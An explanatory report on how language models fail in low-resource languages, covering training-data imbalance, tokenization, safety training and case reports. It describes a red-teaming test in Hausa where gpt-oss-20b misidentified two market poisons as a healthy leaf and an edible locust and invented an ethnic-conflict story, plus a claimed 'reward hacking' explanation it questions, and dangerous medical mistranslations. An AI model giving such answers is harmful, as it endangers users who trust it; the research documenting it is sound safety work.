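# Factual reliability and safety of language models in low-resource languages and local contexts

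## Languages, training data and two kinds of failure

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer questions in dozens of languages, but their answers are often less accurate and less safe in languages that are scarce in the text they learned from. In one reported case, a model was asked in Hausa, a West African language, whether a product from the market was safe to eat, and it said yes even though the product was a poison. The same question in English might have drawn a warning. The language gap is the difference in a model's accuracy or safety between English and another language on matched questions.

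A model may give a wrong answer like that because it handles the language poorly. It may also handle the language quite well but not recognise the product's local name, which is the everyday or market name rather than the scientific or standard English one. Both problems come from how models learn and what text they learn from.

### Learning from text

In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text. After each round of predictions, a training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more likely. Nobody enters facts one by one, so what a model can tell a user about snakebite or rat poison comes largely from sentences on those subjects that happened to be in the text.

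Training on text teaches a model to write fluently more readily than truthfully. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 scientists, explains this with an idea from Bottou and Schölkopf. A model learns sentences and also ways of transforming them, such as changing the subject, tense or place, paraphrasing, or translating. Most of these changes leave a sentence grammatical and plausible, but far fewer leave it true. For example, replacing one person's name with another's can make a correct statement false while it reads just as well. Replacing the name of one powder on a market stall with another can do the same. In a language with plenty of text, many sentences about a substance make the model more likely to produce the true version. In a language with little text, there may be only three such sentences, or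 none, but still enough ordinary prose for the model to learn the grammar.

English supplies more of the training text than any other language. *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice* (Han, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the shares for ROOTS, the 46-language collection that the BigScience research consortium assembled for BLOOM, its open model of 2022. English makes up 30.03 percent of ROOTS, Simplified Chinese 16.16 percent, French 12.9 percent and Spanish 10.85 percent, so four languages account for more than two thirds of it. Hindi, one of the ten most widely spoken languages, has only 5.1 percent as many bytes as English, and Bengali has 3.8 percent. These byte counts overstate the amount of Hindi and Bengali text relative to English, because the usual encoding uses three bytes for a Hindi or Bengali character and one for an English letter.

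BigScience aimed to build a multilingual collection, so 30 percent is probably low for English. The figure is also four years old. Comparable shares for the commercial models of 2026 are hard to find. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) note in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* that developers usually do not even list the languages a model supports. Peppin and colleagues work at Cohere, which builds multilingual models. Specialist text can be even more uneven. Han and colleagues also describe a medical collection of 25.5 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process. It spans six languages and is 41.4 percent English, with no Hindi, Bengali, Arabic or Portuguese.

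### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled datasets for training and testing models, however many people speak it. (In a labelled dataset, people have marked the right answer for each item.) In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted 2,485 languages into six classes by how much unlabelled text and how many labelled datasets each had. They measured the text by counting Wikipedia pages, and the datasets by counting entries in two large catalogues of language data.

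| Class | Label in Joshi and colleagues | Resources in 2020 | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | a small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Amharic, Swahili | 19 | 300 million |
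| 3 | Rising Stars | strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Bengali, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Vietnamese, Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Joshi and colleagues treat classes 0 to 2 as the ones with limited or no data, which is a sensible cutoff. But Han and colleagues call Hindi, Bengali, Arabic and Portuguese low-resource, while Joshi and colleagues put Bengali in class 3 and Hindi higher. A result about "low-resource languages" may therefore come from languages with a large presence on the web, in which case it is a poor guide to how a model does in Amharic. The classes also predate ChatGPT, and some languages have surely gained text and datasets since.

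The number of people who speak a language is a weak guide to how many resources exist for it. Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch, with about 29 million native speakers, to Somali, with about 18 million. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. The two catalogues held 69 items with Dutch data and 2 with Somali data.

More recent counts show the same mismatch. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share them. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and 10 models. Chittagonian has about 13 million speakers and one model. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounts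 for about 30 percent of the variation in the number of models (both on a logarithmic scale). Languages with fewer models than their number of speakers would predict are concentrated in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East, while those with more are overwhelmingly European and include Latin and Old English.

Money, schooling, official status, past language policy and bad luck all affect how much training data a language has. Peppin and colleagues report that 35 volunteers had signed up to write Burmese examples for Aya, Cohere's multilingual project, but withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

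Language models can work to some extent in a language with little text because they carry over some of what they learn from other languages. How much they carry over varies, even between related languages. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2019 test in which a multilingual system had to match English sentences with their counterparts in other languages. It failed on 7.8 percent of sentences for Arabic and 60.71 percent for Amharic, which belongs to the same language family. That system is far older than today's chatbots, and the size of the difference may well have changed. A more persistent limit is that models can only carry over what the text in the larger language contains. A model can learn from English text that a certain pesticide kills people, but if no English text gives the name under which traders in one town sell it, the model can't learn from English that the name refers to that pesticide.

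### Words cut into pieces

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are usually smaller than a word, and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. A common way to build that vocabulary is to start with single characters or bytes and keep joining the pairs that occur together most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, "poison" soon gets its own entry, but the market name of a rat poison in a language with little text probably never does, so the tokenizer splits it into several tokens.

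Splitting a word into fragments plausibly weakens what the model learns about it. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, which training adjusts when the token appears. If "poison" is a single token, every sentence containing it adjusts the same list. A two-letter fragment also appears in hundreds of unrelated words, so its list cannot represent the substance, and the model has to learn what the sequence of fragments means from examples, which are few for a rare word. It is hard to tell how much damage the splitting does by itself, because the words a tokenizer splits are mostly ones that were rare in the training data anyway.

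Peppin and colleagues show that ChatGPT needs more tokens for the same content in less well-resourced scripts, and many more in some non-Latin ones. Since providers commonly charge by the token and models produce text token by token, people who use these scripts may pay more for an answer and wait longer for it.

### Safety training

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may respond to a request for a poison recipe by writing one. Developers therefore train it further. In instruction tuning, they show it requests paired with good answers. In safety training, they reward it for declining to help with harmful requests, often using examples written by people or other models. Declining a request the model judges harmful is called refusal, and declining a harmless one is called over-refusal. For example, a model over-refuses if a farmer asks how to store pesticide away from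 children and it will not discuss pesticide.

English dominates these later stages even more than it does pre-training. Instruction-tuning datasets are almost entirely in English, according to Peppin and colleagues, and safety work also concentrates on English. Developers hope that a model trained to refuse harmful requests in English will also refuse them in Zulu, but this depends on the same uneven carry-over between languages. Peppin and colleagues expect the imbalance to reinforce itself, because developers now generate much of their training data with existing models, which produce good examples mainly in languages they already handle well.

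Translating the English safety examples would not fully solve the problem either. The United Nations panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that runs through mobile money platforms in local languages. A model trained to spot the frauds that English speakers worry about may not recognise this one.

### False answers and harmful help

A factual error is a false statement in answer to an ordinary question. A safety failure is an answer that could lead to harm, either by helping with a harmful request or by endangering a well-meaning user. Some answers are both, such as telling someone that a poison is food. But a model can rarely give false answers to harmless questions and still often help with harmful requests, or the reverse.

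A model's refusal training can fail in a local language even when its facts about the region's plants are right. For example, a user might ask in that language whether a wild tuber is edible, and the model might correctly answer that it is poisonous unless the cook soaks it for several days. Another user might ask in the same language how to serve the tuber to a neighbour so that he falls ill and suspects nothing, and the model might give accurate instructions.

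Suppose a model refuses every request for help poisoning someone, in every language its developers tested. A mother asks it whether she can give her child a seed she bought at the market. The seed is poisonous, but the model does not recognize its local name, mistakes it for a spice with a similar name, and answers yes. Better refusal training would not have prevented this mistake, because nothing in her question looks harmful.

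Both cases are invented, but they show why a score on one kind of test cannot replace a score on the other. A model can even appear safe because it lacks information. If it has none about the tuber, it cannot explain how to poison anyone with it. Training a model on more information about a language and a region could therefore make it more dangerous when someone intends harm, unless its refusals improve as well.

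The two kinds of failure are easy to confuse. The panel writes that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resourced languages than in English and that safeguards against misuse may not fit local patterns, citing two works. *All Languages Matter* (Wang et al., 2024) concerns the safety of models across languages. *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2025) concerns medical translation, where the danger comes from getting the meaning wrong.

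The two kinds of failure also have different remedies. For missing knowledge, developers often turn to retrieval, in which the system searches for documents and bases its answer on them. This works only if somebody has written the right document and the search recognises the name the user typed. For a weak grasp of the user's language, developers can use machine translation to turn the question into English, have the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. If the first translation replaces the name of a poison with that of a spice, an accurate answer about the spice can endanger the user.

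### Whether the gap is narrowing

In its report, which the United Nations (2026) released on 1 July, the panel also says recent studies indicate that performance gaps between dominant and underrepresented languages "persist and are not narrowing". That is a claim about change over time, and the three works cited for it are an odd choice of evidence.

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, review how researchers test for and reduce social bias in languages other than English. Bartl and colleagues (2025) survey gender bias in language processing and computer vision. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI, 2026) presents its *AI for the Global South* as a set of 12 research priorities. Going by their stated subjects, none of the three is a study that tested successive generations of models on the same questions in the same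 languages. Such a study would be needed to show whether a gap is closing.

The best evidence of a trend in these sources is about resources, where Occhini and colleagues found growing inequality between languages in archived copies of Hugging Face from each December between 2020 and 2025. English gained up to 50,000 new models in a year, while languages at the bottom of the ranking, such as Kuanyama in Namibia and Angola or Wolaytta in Ethiopia, gained about four. The concentration was even higher when they excluded multilingual models, so it is not caused by a few systems that are claimed to cover hundreds of languages.

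Occhini and colleagues stress that a model's presence on the site records effort, not quality. The gap in resources between languages could widen while the gap in answer quality shrinks, if large models get better at applying knowledge learned from English to other languages. The gap in answer quality could also shrink for school physics but not for the names of things on a market stall.

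## Reported cases of dangerous answers

A case report describes one or a few conversations in which a language model gave a dangerous answer. It can prove that a certain kind of mistake happens, and it may reveal one that nobody had thought to test for. But cases that sound similar can have very different outcomes. In some, a person acted on the answer and lost money or damaged their health (documented harm). In others, somebody caught the mistake in time (a near miss). In still others, nobody was in danger because a researcher asked the question to test the model.

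A researcher testing a model in Hausa found that it treated poisons sold in markets as good for people. There is no report that anyone ate them.

### Two market poisons in Hausa

Inuwa-Dutse (2025), in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, tested gpt-oss-20b in Hausa, which he says over 100 million people speak across northern Nigeria, southern Niger and other parts of West and Central Africa. OpenAI released the model on 5 August 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. OpenAI says it has 20.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and uses 3.6 billion of them for each token. Inuwa-Dutse chose it partly because a model of that size runs on modest hardware. Slator's *Why OpenAI's Open-Weight GPT-OSS Is Getting the Language Industry's Attention* reports that the model was trained mostly on English text.

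Inuwa-Dutse followed the rules of a red-teaming competition, in which entrants try to make a model fail, and used the unmodified model on its official website. He asked two questions about poisons, each time requesting information about a product's benefits for human health and then asking why the product is important. The products were fiya-fiya, which he identifies as the insecticide cypermethrin, and shinkafar bera (literally "rat's rice"), which he identifies as a form of aluminium phosphide, a rat poison.

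The model identified neither fiya-fiya nor shinkafar bera correctly. It described fiya-fiya as a name for the moringa leaf in some Hausa villages, and the leaf as valuable for health and for the economy of northern Nigeria. It identified shinkafar bera as a locust, gave the Latin name, and began to list what 100 grams of it contain.

Inuwa-Dutse summarises these answers as recommending the two poisons for human consumption. The summary is fair about the danger, since someone who trusts the model would believe that a product called fiya-fiya is good for them. But it is less accurate about the mistake, because in the answers he prints, the model describes a leaf and an insect and never calls an insecticide or a rat poison safe. A user holding the packet might notice that it contains neither leaves nor locusts, but someone who had only heard the name would not have that clue.

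Both questions also assume that the product has a health benefit, so a good answer has to reject that assumption. Inuwa-Dutse says "I don't know" would have been enough for fiya-fiya. The test is realistic because people do ask leading questions. However, it is harder than asking what fiya-fiya is, and he does not report asking that neutral question.

Inuwa-Dutse ran what he calls a quick survey of 61 people to find out whether locals know these products. Of these, 98 percent, or 60 people, said the substances were toxic, and the other person had never heard of them. He does not say who the respondents were or how he found them. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the names are obscure or ambiguous, and it suggests that most adults in the area would not need to ask about them. The people at risk would be those who do not know the product, such as a child, a newcomer or a relative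 abroad.

The paper's biggest gap is that Inuwa-Dutse rates the failures as "100% consistent across runs" without giving the number of runs. A model that errs on only a quarter of runs would fail both of two runs about 6 percent of the time, but fifty failures in fifty runs would be very unlikely unless the model erred on at least 94 percent of runs. He also doesn't state which of the model's three reasoning levels he used. Although he describes a method that leads up to a harmful request over several steps, he prints the poison questions alone, so it is unclear whether any conversation came before them.

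The paper gives other examples of the same weakness. When asked how Hausa farmers grow *taliya* (spaghetti) and *alkaki* (a local cake), and when to plant them, the model recommended planting the spaghetti in the first half of May and the cake in late June. When asked what *warin baki* (bad breath) means, it gave a meaningless definition. Inuwa-Dutse then mentioned a conflict that bad breath had supposedly caused and asked for the full story. The model invented a history of disputes between Hausa and Fulani people, in which *warin baki* meant rumour. It also agreed to build a story about ethnic grievances around a demeaning proverb, and its visible reasoning included the idea that people might take a greeting of peace as aggression.

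Inuwa-Dutse attributes the failures to "linguistic reward hacking". Reward hacking occurs when a system in training earns reward without doing what the developers wanted. On his account, training rewarded fluent, agreeable Hausa more than true or safe Hausa, and polite phrases such as *mun gode* ("thank you") made the model less cautious. The evidence for this is weak. He did not examine the training or report a comparison of the same question with and without thanks, and the two poison questions, as printed, contain no thanks. A simpler explanation for most of his examples is that the model misunderstood some common Hausa words and answered as if the questions' assumptions were true.

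No one appears to have published a repeat of the poison questions, either on gpt-oss-20b or on a later model. Two later Hausa studies used different prompts. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on adversarial prompts about West African threats such as online fraud. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites Inuwa-Dutse but tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on harmful requests translated from an English collection. Whether today's leading models recognise fiya-fiya is therefore an open question. It would be easy to test, since both prompts are in print and anyone can download the original model for comparison.

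Other researchers have begun to cite the case as an established finding. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review by Lemofouet and others, refers to a model "deployed in Hausa" that presented toxic products as safe for humans. The source is one researcher typing into a public website, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean a Hausa service with real customers.

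### The substances and the people they poison

Cypermethrin and aluminium phosphide are both in ordinary use. *A Review of Insect Pest Management in Vegetable Crop Production in Nigeria* lists cypermethrin among the synthetic insecticides that Nigerian vegetable growers use to kill insects on contact. *Highlighting the need for pesticides safety training in Nigeria* reports that it was also among the most common pesticides interviewers found in farm households in Rivers State, in southern Nigeria. *Outbreak of carbofuran and bifenthrin poisoning in siblings*, a clinical paper from Saudi Arabia, describes aluminium phosphide as a highly toxic insecticide and rodenticide.

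Many of the people who handle such products have little reliable information about them. *Pesticide Safety Awareness among Rural Farmers in Dadinkowa, Gombe State, Nigeria*, a study from the Hausa-speaking north, links pesticide poisoning to limited access to information, training and safety equipment. A chatbot on a phone could help provide the information, but only if it recognizes the names people use for the products.

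Accidental pesticide poisonings are hard to count. According to the Pan American Health Organization's page *Highly hazardous pesticides*, the data are too limited to estimate the overall health impact worldwide. *Worldwide unintentional acute pesticide poisonings* (Boedeker, Watts and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless estimates 402 to 433 million unintentional poisonings a year, about 11,000 of them fatal. Non-fatal cases are most numerous in southern Asia, followed by south-eastern Asia and east Africa.

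The estimate of deaths is much firmer than the estimate of cases. The publications that Boedeker and colleagues reviewed reported about 370,000 cases a year, less than a thousandth of the review's worldwide estimate. Boedeker and colleagues extrapolated the rest from surveys that ask a sample of farmers about poisoning and often rely on the farmers' own reports of symptoms. They applied the resulting rate to all the farmers in a country, and then to countries without data. The estimate of deaths required far less extrapolation, with 9,182 reported and about 11,000 estimated.

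An older figure of 385 million poisonings a year, from an article by Boedeker and others, still circulates even though the journal *BMC Public Health* retracted the article in October 2024. According to the editor's *Retraction Note* (2024), the calculation treated figures on whether people had ever been poisoned as yearly figures, and assumed a yearly figure where a study gave no time frame. Both sides have a stake in the figure. The researchers belong to the Pesticide Action Network, a group of organisations opposed to pesticides, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal pulls pesticide article a year after authors engaged lawyer* (2024). One of the critical letters, *Letter to the editor* (2021) by Dunn, Reed and Neumann, came from CropLife, which Boedeker and colleagues describe as a pesticide industry lobbying organisation. Boedeker and colleagues maintain that the flaw barely affected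 the result, and their new analysis includes calculations that leave out countries with the disputed kind of survey.

These numbers show that pesticides injure a great many people, but they cannot measure the danger from chatbots. Boedeker and colleagues focus on exposure at work, which they consider the most likely source of unintentional poisoning, and nobody counts the people who swallow a product after reading bad advice. UNICEF's estimate that pesticide poisoning kills about 375 children a year is just as hard to apply, because it includes intentional cases.

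Data are especially scarce where Hausa speakers live. *Global Epidemiological and Demographic Characteristics of Acute Poisoning* draws on 72 studies, and 7 percent of their cases came from Africa. That share probably reflects where researchers and poison centres are more than where poisonings happen. Boedeker and colleagues left out publications in languages other than English, German and Spanish, so they would have excluded a French-language study from Niger, where many people speak Hausa.

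### Similar mistakes in Chinese and English

In July 2026 a farmer in eastern China lost his sesame crop after following a chatbot's advice. The Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* reports that the farmer, a 67-year-old named Wu from Chuzhou in Anhui province, had used an AI app for about a year to decide when to sow, spray and fertilise. He doubted its answers at first, but they proved useful, and he eventually stopped checking them. On 10 July he asked how to treat both weeds and pests in his sesame field with a single drone spraying. The app recommended two herbicides and two insecticides, and Wu sprayed the whole field. The next day the sesame was dying faster than the weeds. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop* (2026) puts the loss at 150,000 yuan, about 22,000 US dollars.

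Agricultural technicians blamed one of the herbicides, fomesafen. It kills broadleaf weeds, and sesame is a broadleaf plant, as TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* points out. When Wu went back to the app, it also gave fomesafen as the likely cause. The model apparently had access to this information but did not provide it when he needed it. According to IBTimes UK's *China Farmer Reportedly Loses Nearly 25 Acres of Sesame*, the company's support team acknowledged that the app had no verified agronomic database and summarised public information from the internet. Wu had not paid attention to a notice above the chat window that told users to verify the answers.

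Neither explanation for the Hausa error fits Wu's case. He presumably wrote in Chinese, which is not a low-resource language, and his question mentioned only sesame, weeds and pests, with no market name for the model to misread.

This case caused documented harm, at least to property. The OECD's monitor of AI events separates incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where it might have. Its entry *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026) classes the case as an incident, but the AI-generated summary gets the size of the field wrong. The field measured 150 mu. A mu is a fifteenth of a hectare, so the field was ten hectares, or about 25 acres, and the OECD's figure is six times too large. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* converts the area correctly. Some English-language reports also garble the herbicide's name. TechRadar calls it "flusulfasulfaether",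 IBTimes UK's *Farmer Follows AI App's Pesticide Advice* identifies it as fomesafen, and a second IBTimes UK article appears to call it "flufenazate".

The number of articles is also misleading because several retell the same account. They trace it, directly or through other outlets, to Litchi News, the Chinese outlet that Wu approached himself. None of them names the app or the model behind it.

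Poison hemlock is a deadly plant with feathery leaves like those of a carrot. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT 'Nearly Kills' Woman After Falsely Claiming Poisonous Plant is Safe* describes how a friend of Kristi, an English-speaking YouTuber, photographed a plant on her property and asked ChatGPT what it was. ChatGPT identified it as carrot tops. It listed poison hemlock among the lookalikes, but when the friend asked directly whether the plant was hemlock, it repeated its answer because the photo supposedly did not show hollow stems with purple blotches. According to the article, the photo clearly showed them. Kristi tried Google Lens, an image search tool, which immediately identified the plant as hemlock. Her friend then gave ChatGPT the same photo on another device, and this time it answered that the plant was dangerous.

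According to the article's opening, the woman ate the plant, but the rest of the article describes her checking with Kristi first. The second account fits the details better, so this looks like a near miss, known mainly from what Kristi posted on Instagram. The article doesn't give the ChatGPT version or the date of the conversation, though it includes a social media post from 6 January 2026.

| | Hausa product questions | Sesame field | Hemlock photo |
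|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Error found by a tester | Documented harm: a lost crop | Near miss |
| Language | Hausa | Chinese, presumably | English |
| Model | gpt-oss-20b | Unnamed | ChatGPT, version unknown |
| Date | Published October 2025 | 10 July 2026 | Unknown |
| Mistake | Took two poisons for a leaf and an insect | Recommended a herbicide that kills the crop | Took a poisonous plant for a food plant |
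| Evidence | Excerpts of the model's answers | The farmer's account and technicians' findings, as the press reported them | The YouTuber's posts, as the press reported them |

In both the hemlock and fiya-fiya cases, the model mistook something poisonous for a harmless plant and explained its answer confidently. But the hemlock conversation was in English and started from a photo, so neither a low-resource language nor a local name played any part in it. A model that makes this kind of mistake in English could have made it in Hausa for the same reasons, so the Hausa answers alone cannot show that the language caused the mistake.

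It would also be wrong to conclude that language makes no difference, because one bad answer in each of three languages could occur whether the error rates are equal or very unequal.

### What case reports leave out

We can't calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many similar questions people asked. Nobody knows how many farmers got good advice from the same app that month, or how many people showed ChatGPT a photo of hemlock and received a proper warning. Tests have the same problem if the tester publishes only failures. Inuwa-Dutse prints six exchanges in Hausa and marks all six as wrong, but he calls them "some examples" and does not report how often the model answered correctly.

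The language with more reported cases can be the one with the lower error rate, because the number of reports also depends on how many people ask and how likely a mistake is to reach the press. Suppose English speakers ask a million questions about plants and poisons, the model gets one in a thousand dangerously wrong, and one mistake in a hundred makes the news. That produces ten news stories. Now suppose Hausa speakers ask ten thousand such questions, the model gets one in twenty dangerously wrong, and one mistake in a thousand makes the news. The expected number of stories is 0.5. In this invented example, the error rate is fifty times higher in Hausa, but English produces twenty times as many stories. The lack of a reported poisoning in Hausa is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

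Checking a case also requires a fixed model version. The Hausa study best meets this requirement, because gpt-oss-20b is a named model whose weights stay the same once downloaded. Nobody can repeat Wu's conversation without knowing which app he used. OpenAI changes the model behind ChatGPT from time to time, so the hemlock photo might get a better or worse answer today. Even a fixed version can answer differently from one attempt to the next, because chatbots usually choose each token partly at random. That may be why the friend's second device gave the right answer, but it could also have been running another version or lacked the earlier conversation, and one attempt isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

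The most important missing evidence on the language gap is how the model answers matching questions in English. Inuwa-Dutse writes that English-language safeguards would likely have flagged or refused some of the insulting content the model produced in Hausa, but he reports no English test. Translating the poison questions would not be enough if the translator also replaced fiya-fiya with cypermethrin, because both the language and the product name would change. Separating the two effects takes four versions of each question: one with the market name and one with the chemical name, in both Hausa and English. If the model fails on fiya-fiya in both languages but gives a proper warning about cypermethrin in both, the problem is the name. If it fails on both names in Hausa and on neither in English, the problem is its Hausa. Each version should also have a neutral form that only asks what the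 product is, since a model that can identify a product as poisonous may still go along with a question that assumes it is healthy.

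## Translation errors in medical text

Case reports rarely show how often a system gets things right. This is easier to measure in machine translation, because the original sentence determines what the output should mean. Researchers can run several hundred sentences through a system, ask speakers of the target language to mark the mistakes, and count the correct and incorrect translations.

Translation errors can also affect assistants that work in English behind the scenes, machine-translating the user's question and then the answer. The United Nations panel mentions one in Rwanda that gives health workers clinical support with translation into and from Kinyarwanda. Even if the model answers correctly, the translation back can introduce an error. If it drops "not" from "do not give this to children", the user gets the opposite of safe advice and has no way to notice. Either translation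 can fail, so if each gets the crucial word right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, about one answer in ten goes wrong.

### A test in Amharic and Tigrinya

The most detailed evidence on dangerous errors concerns Google Translate. Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, used it to translate medical sentences from English into Amharic and Tigrinya, two related languages of the Horn of Africa. They chose it because anyone can use it and some physicians already use it with patients. The alternatives they tried looked worse, because a small version of NLLB, Meta's open translation model, made more dangerous errors in Amharic, and GPT-4o produced some nonexistent Amharic words.

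The study used 500 sentences for each language. Half were general health information from the World Health Organization (WHO) website, and the rest were communication between physicians and patients from discharge summaries at a Boston hospital.

They chose the sentences in two ways. First, they used Google Translate to translate each English sentence into Amharic or Tigrinya and back. A program scored how close the result was in meaning to the original, and they drew sentences at random from three score bands: below 0.35, 0.35 to 0.7, and above 0.7. Second, they used another program to count medical terms and set a threshold of seven per sentence, presumably a minimum, because medical terms had caused the most trouble in a pilot.

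This was a sensible way to collect many kinds of error, but it makes the error rates unrepresentative of ordinary medical text. Most sentences in a typical leaflet have far fewer than seven medical terms, and a random sample of leaflets might include few sentences from the lowest band.

Native speakers of the two languages then labelled every translation for adequacy (whether it kept the meaning of the source) and clinical risk (how much harm an error could do to a patient). Clinical risk had five levels: insignificant, mild, moderate, high and life-threatening. A physician who speaks both languages reviewed the labels, and the group settled disagreements in weekly meetings. All three labellers were authors, and the physician saw the existing labels rather than labelling the translations independently. Nigatu and colleagues also give no figure for how often independent labellers would agree.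 The distinction between moderate and high risk is therefore somewhat uncertain, though the worst examples are clearly dangerous.

### Six kinds of error

Nigatu and colleagues sorted the errors into six types.

| Error type | English source | Meaning of the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Medical terms and procedures | home with oral antibiotics | home with oral insecticide (Tigrinya) |
| Omission | strict non-weight bearing | strict weight bearing |
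| Synonyms | no blood in the stool | no blood in the small chair (Amharic) |
| Word order and tense | you required a transfusion | you will require a transfusion |
| Figurative language | aim to wean down this medication | aim to cut off breasts (Amharic) |
| Measurement units | 5 pounds | 5 kilograms |

Google Translate consistently translated "antibiotics" as the Tigrinya word for insecticide, in both the hospital sentences and the WHO ones. In one translation, the hospital had given the patient insecticide through a drip and was sending them home with more to swallow. In another, insecticide usually cures three bacterial sexually transmitted infections. Nigatu and colleagues rated both translations as life-threatening.

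The error was consistent, so translating the sentence again or comparing two leaflets from the same system would not have helped. Other terms were also repeatedly mistranslated. In Tigrinya, gonorrhoea became diabetes, smallpox became syphilis, and fever became coughing. In Amharic, a seizure became erosion and a blood count became blood pressure.

Plausible mistranslations may well do more harm than absurd ones because they are harder to spot. A patient who reads about blood in a chair will probably realise that something is wrong, but one who reads that they have diabetes when they have gonorrhoea may not, because the sentence makes sense.

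Omissions are hard to notice for the same reason. Google Translate dropped the negation from "non-weight bearing", which produced a clear instruction to do what the doctor had forbidden. In another sentence, which Nigatu and colleagues rated life-threatening, the Amharic translation left out the drug's name but kept the dose, so the patient would read how much to take and how often, but not which drug. The paper gives the drug as amoxicillin, but the original named a different one. The terms for using the hospital data restrict publication, so Nigatu and colleagues reworded all the hospital examples and changed drug names and doses.

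The unit error came from an instruction that probably meant the patient should alert the doctor after gaining more than 5 pounds. The translation said 5 kilograms, which is 11 pounds, so a patient following it would wait until they had gained more than twice as much.

Several errors probably reflect the text that translation systems learn from. Google Translate took "mass" to mean a collection, for example, and Nigatu and colleagues suggest that the word often has that meaning in general translation data and rarely means a lump. This explanation fits the pattern of errors, but they did not test it, and nobody outside Google can inspect the training data. Errors can also combine, as when "apply gauze dressing" became "wear gasoline cloth" in Amharic because the system mistook gauze for gasoline and a dressing for clothing.

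### How dangerous the errors were

Across both languages, 46.6 percent of the physician-patient translations were inadequate, compared with 38.5 percent of the general health information translations. The physician-patient text also had more of the dangerous errors. In Amharic, 7.75 percent of its inadequate translations (ten or eleven sentences) were life-threatening, compared with one sentence in the general health information.

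Nigatu and colleagues also report that, in each language, over 17 percent of mistranslations in physician-patient text carried a high clinical risk. The figure may instead be a percentage of all 250 sentences, since the chart they describe includes sentences with no error. That would mean more than 40 high-risk sentences per language.

Most of the high-risk and life-threatening errors involved medical terms and procedures. Omissions made up a larger share of the life-threatening errors than of the high-risk ones, because the omitted text was often a negation, a drug name or a whole phrase of instructions.

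A system that translates public health leaflets acceptably could therefore still be dangerous for discharge instructions. The comparison between the two kinds of text is more informative than the error rates themselves, because Nigatu and colleagues applied the same selection rules to both. However, each kind came from a single source, and notes from a clinic in Addis Ababa or Asmara might contain fewer American idioms and no measurements in pounds.

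### Rewording the English and going through Arabic

Nigatu and colleagues could not change Google Translate, so they had Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, reword the English sentences before translation to remove idioms and ambiguity. This corrected some errors. "Adhesion", which Google Translate had translated as glue, became "tissue bands", and 5 pounds became 2.27 kilograms. But the model sometimes added information. One source sentence mentioned a stump without naming the limb, and the translation of the reworded version referred to the remaining part of the patient's hand.

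They also tried pivoting, which means translating through a third language. They chose Arabic because it is related to both target languages and Google Translate handles it well. In the pilot, only 3 of 50 Arabic translations were inadequate. Pivoting helped with some ambiguous words. For example, the direct translation of a sentence about a disease that "has been progressing" meant that the disease was improving. Translating through Arabic removed the ambiguity and gave a correct translation.

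Rewording and pivoting both produced more error-free translations and fewer with life-threatening errors. In the physician-patient text, rewording cut the share of high-risk translations by 3.6 percentage points in Amharic, and pivoting cut it by 6.8 points in Tigrinya. Life-threatening errors remained in that text in both languages with either method.

They conclude that neither method works when the underlying translation system is poor. That is a little harsh given these improvements, but right about the most serious problem. With either method, the system still translated "antibiotics" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya, apparently because it lacked the right word. Making the rest of the sentence clearer could even increase the danger, since a patient is more likely to follow a clear instruction to take insecticide than a garbled one.

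### Back-translation as a check

Back-translation means translating a text into another language and back again to see what was lost. It appeals to doctors because they can do it without knowing Tigrinya. Nigatu and colleagues used it to choose sentences partly because Mehandru and others had found that it helps physicians detect critical errors.

Checking a translation by translating it back into English fails if the system makes matching mistakes in both directions. If it always turns "antibiotic" into the Tigrinya word for insecticide and that word back into "antibiotic", the doctor sees a perfect English sentence while the patient reads about insecticide. A correct translation can also come back garbled, so that the doctor discards it. The Amharic and Tigrinya data could show how often the check misses an error, because native speakers labelled sentences from all three similarity bands,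 but Nigatu and colleagues do not report how many dangerous translations came from the top band.

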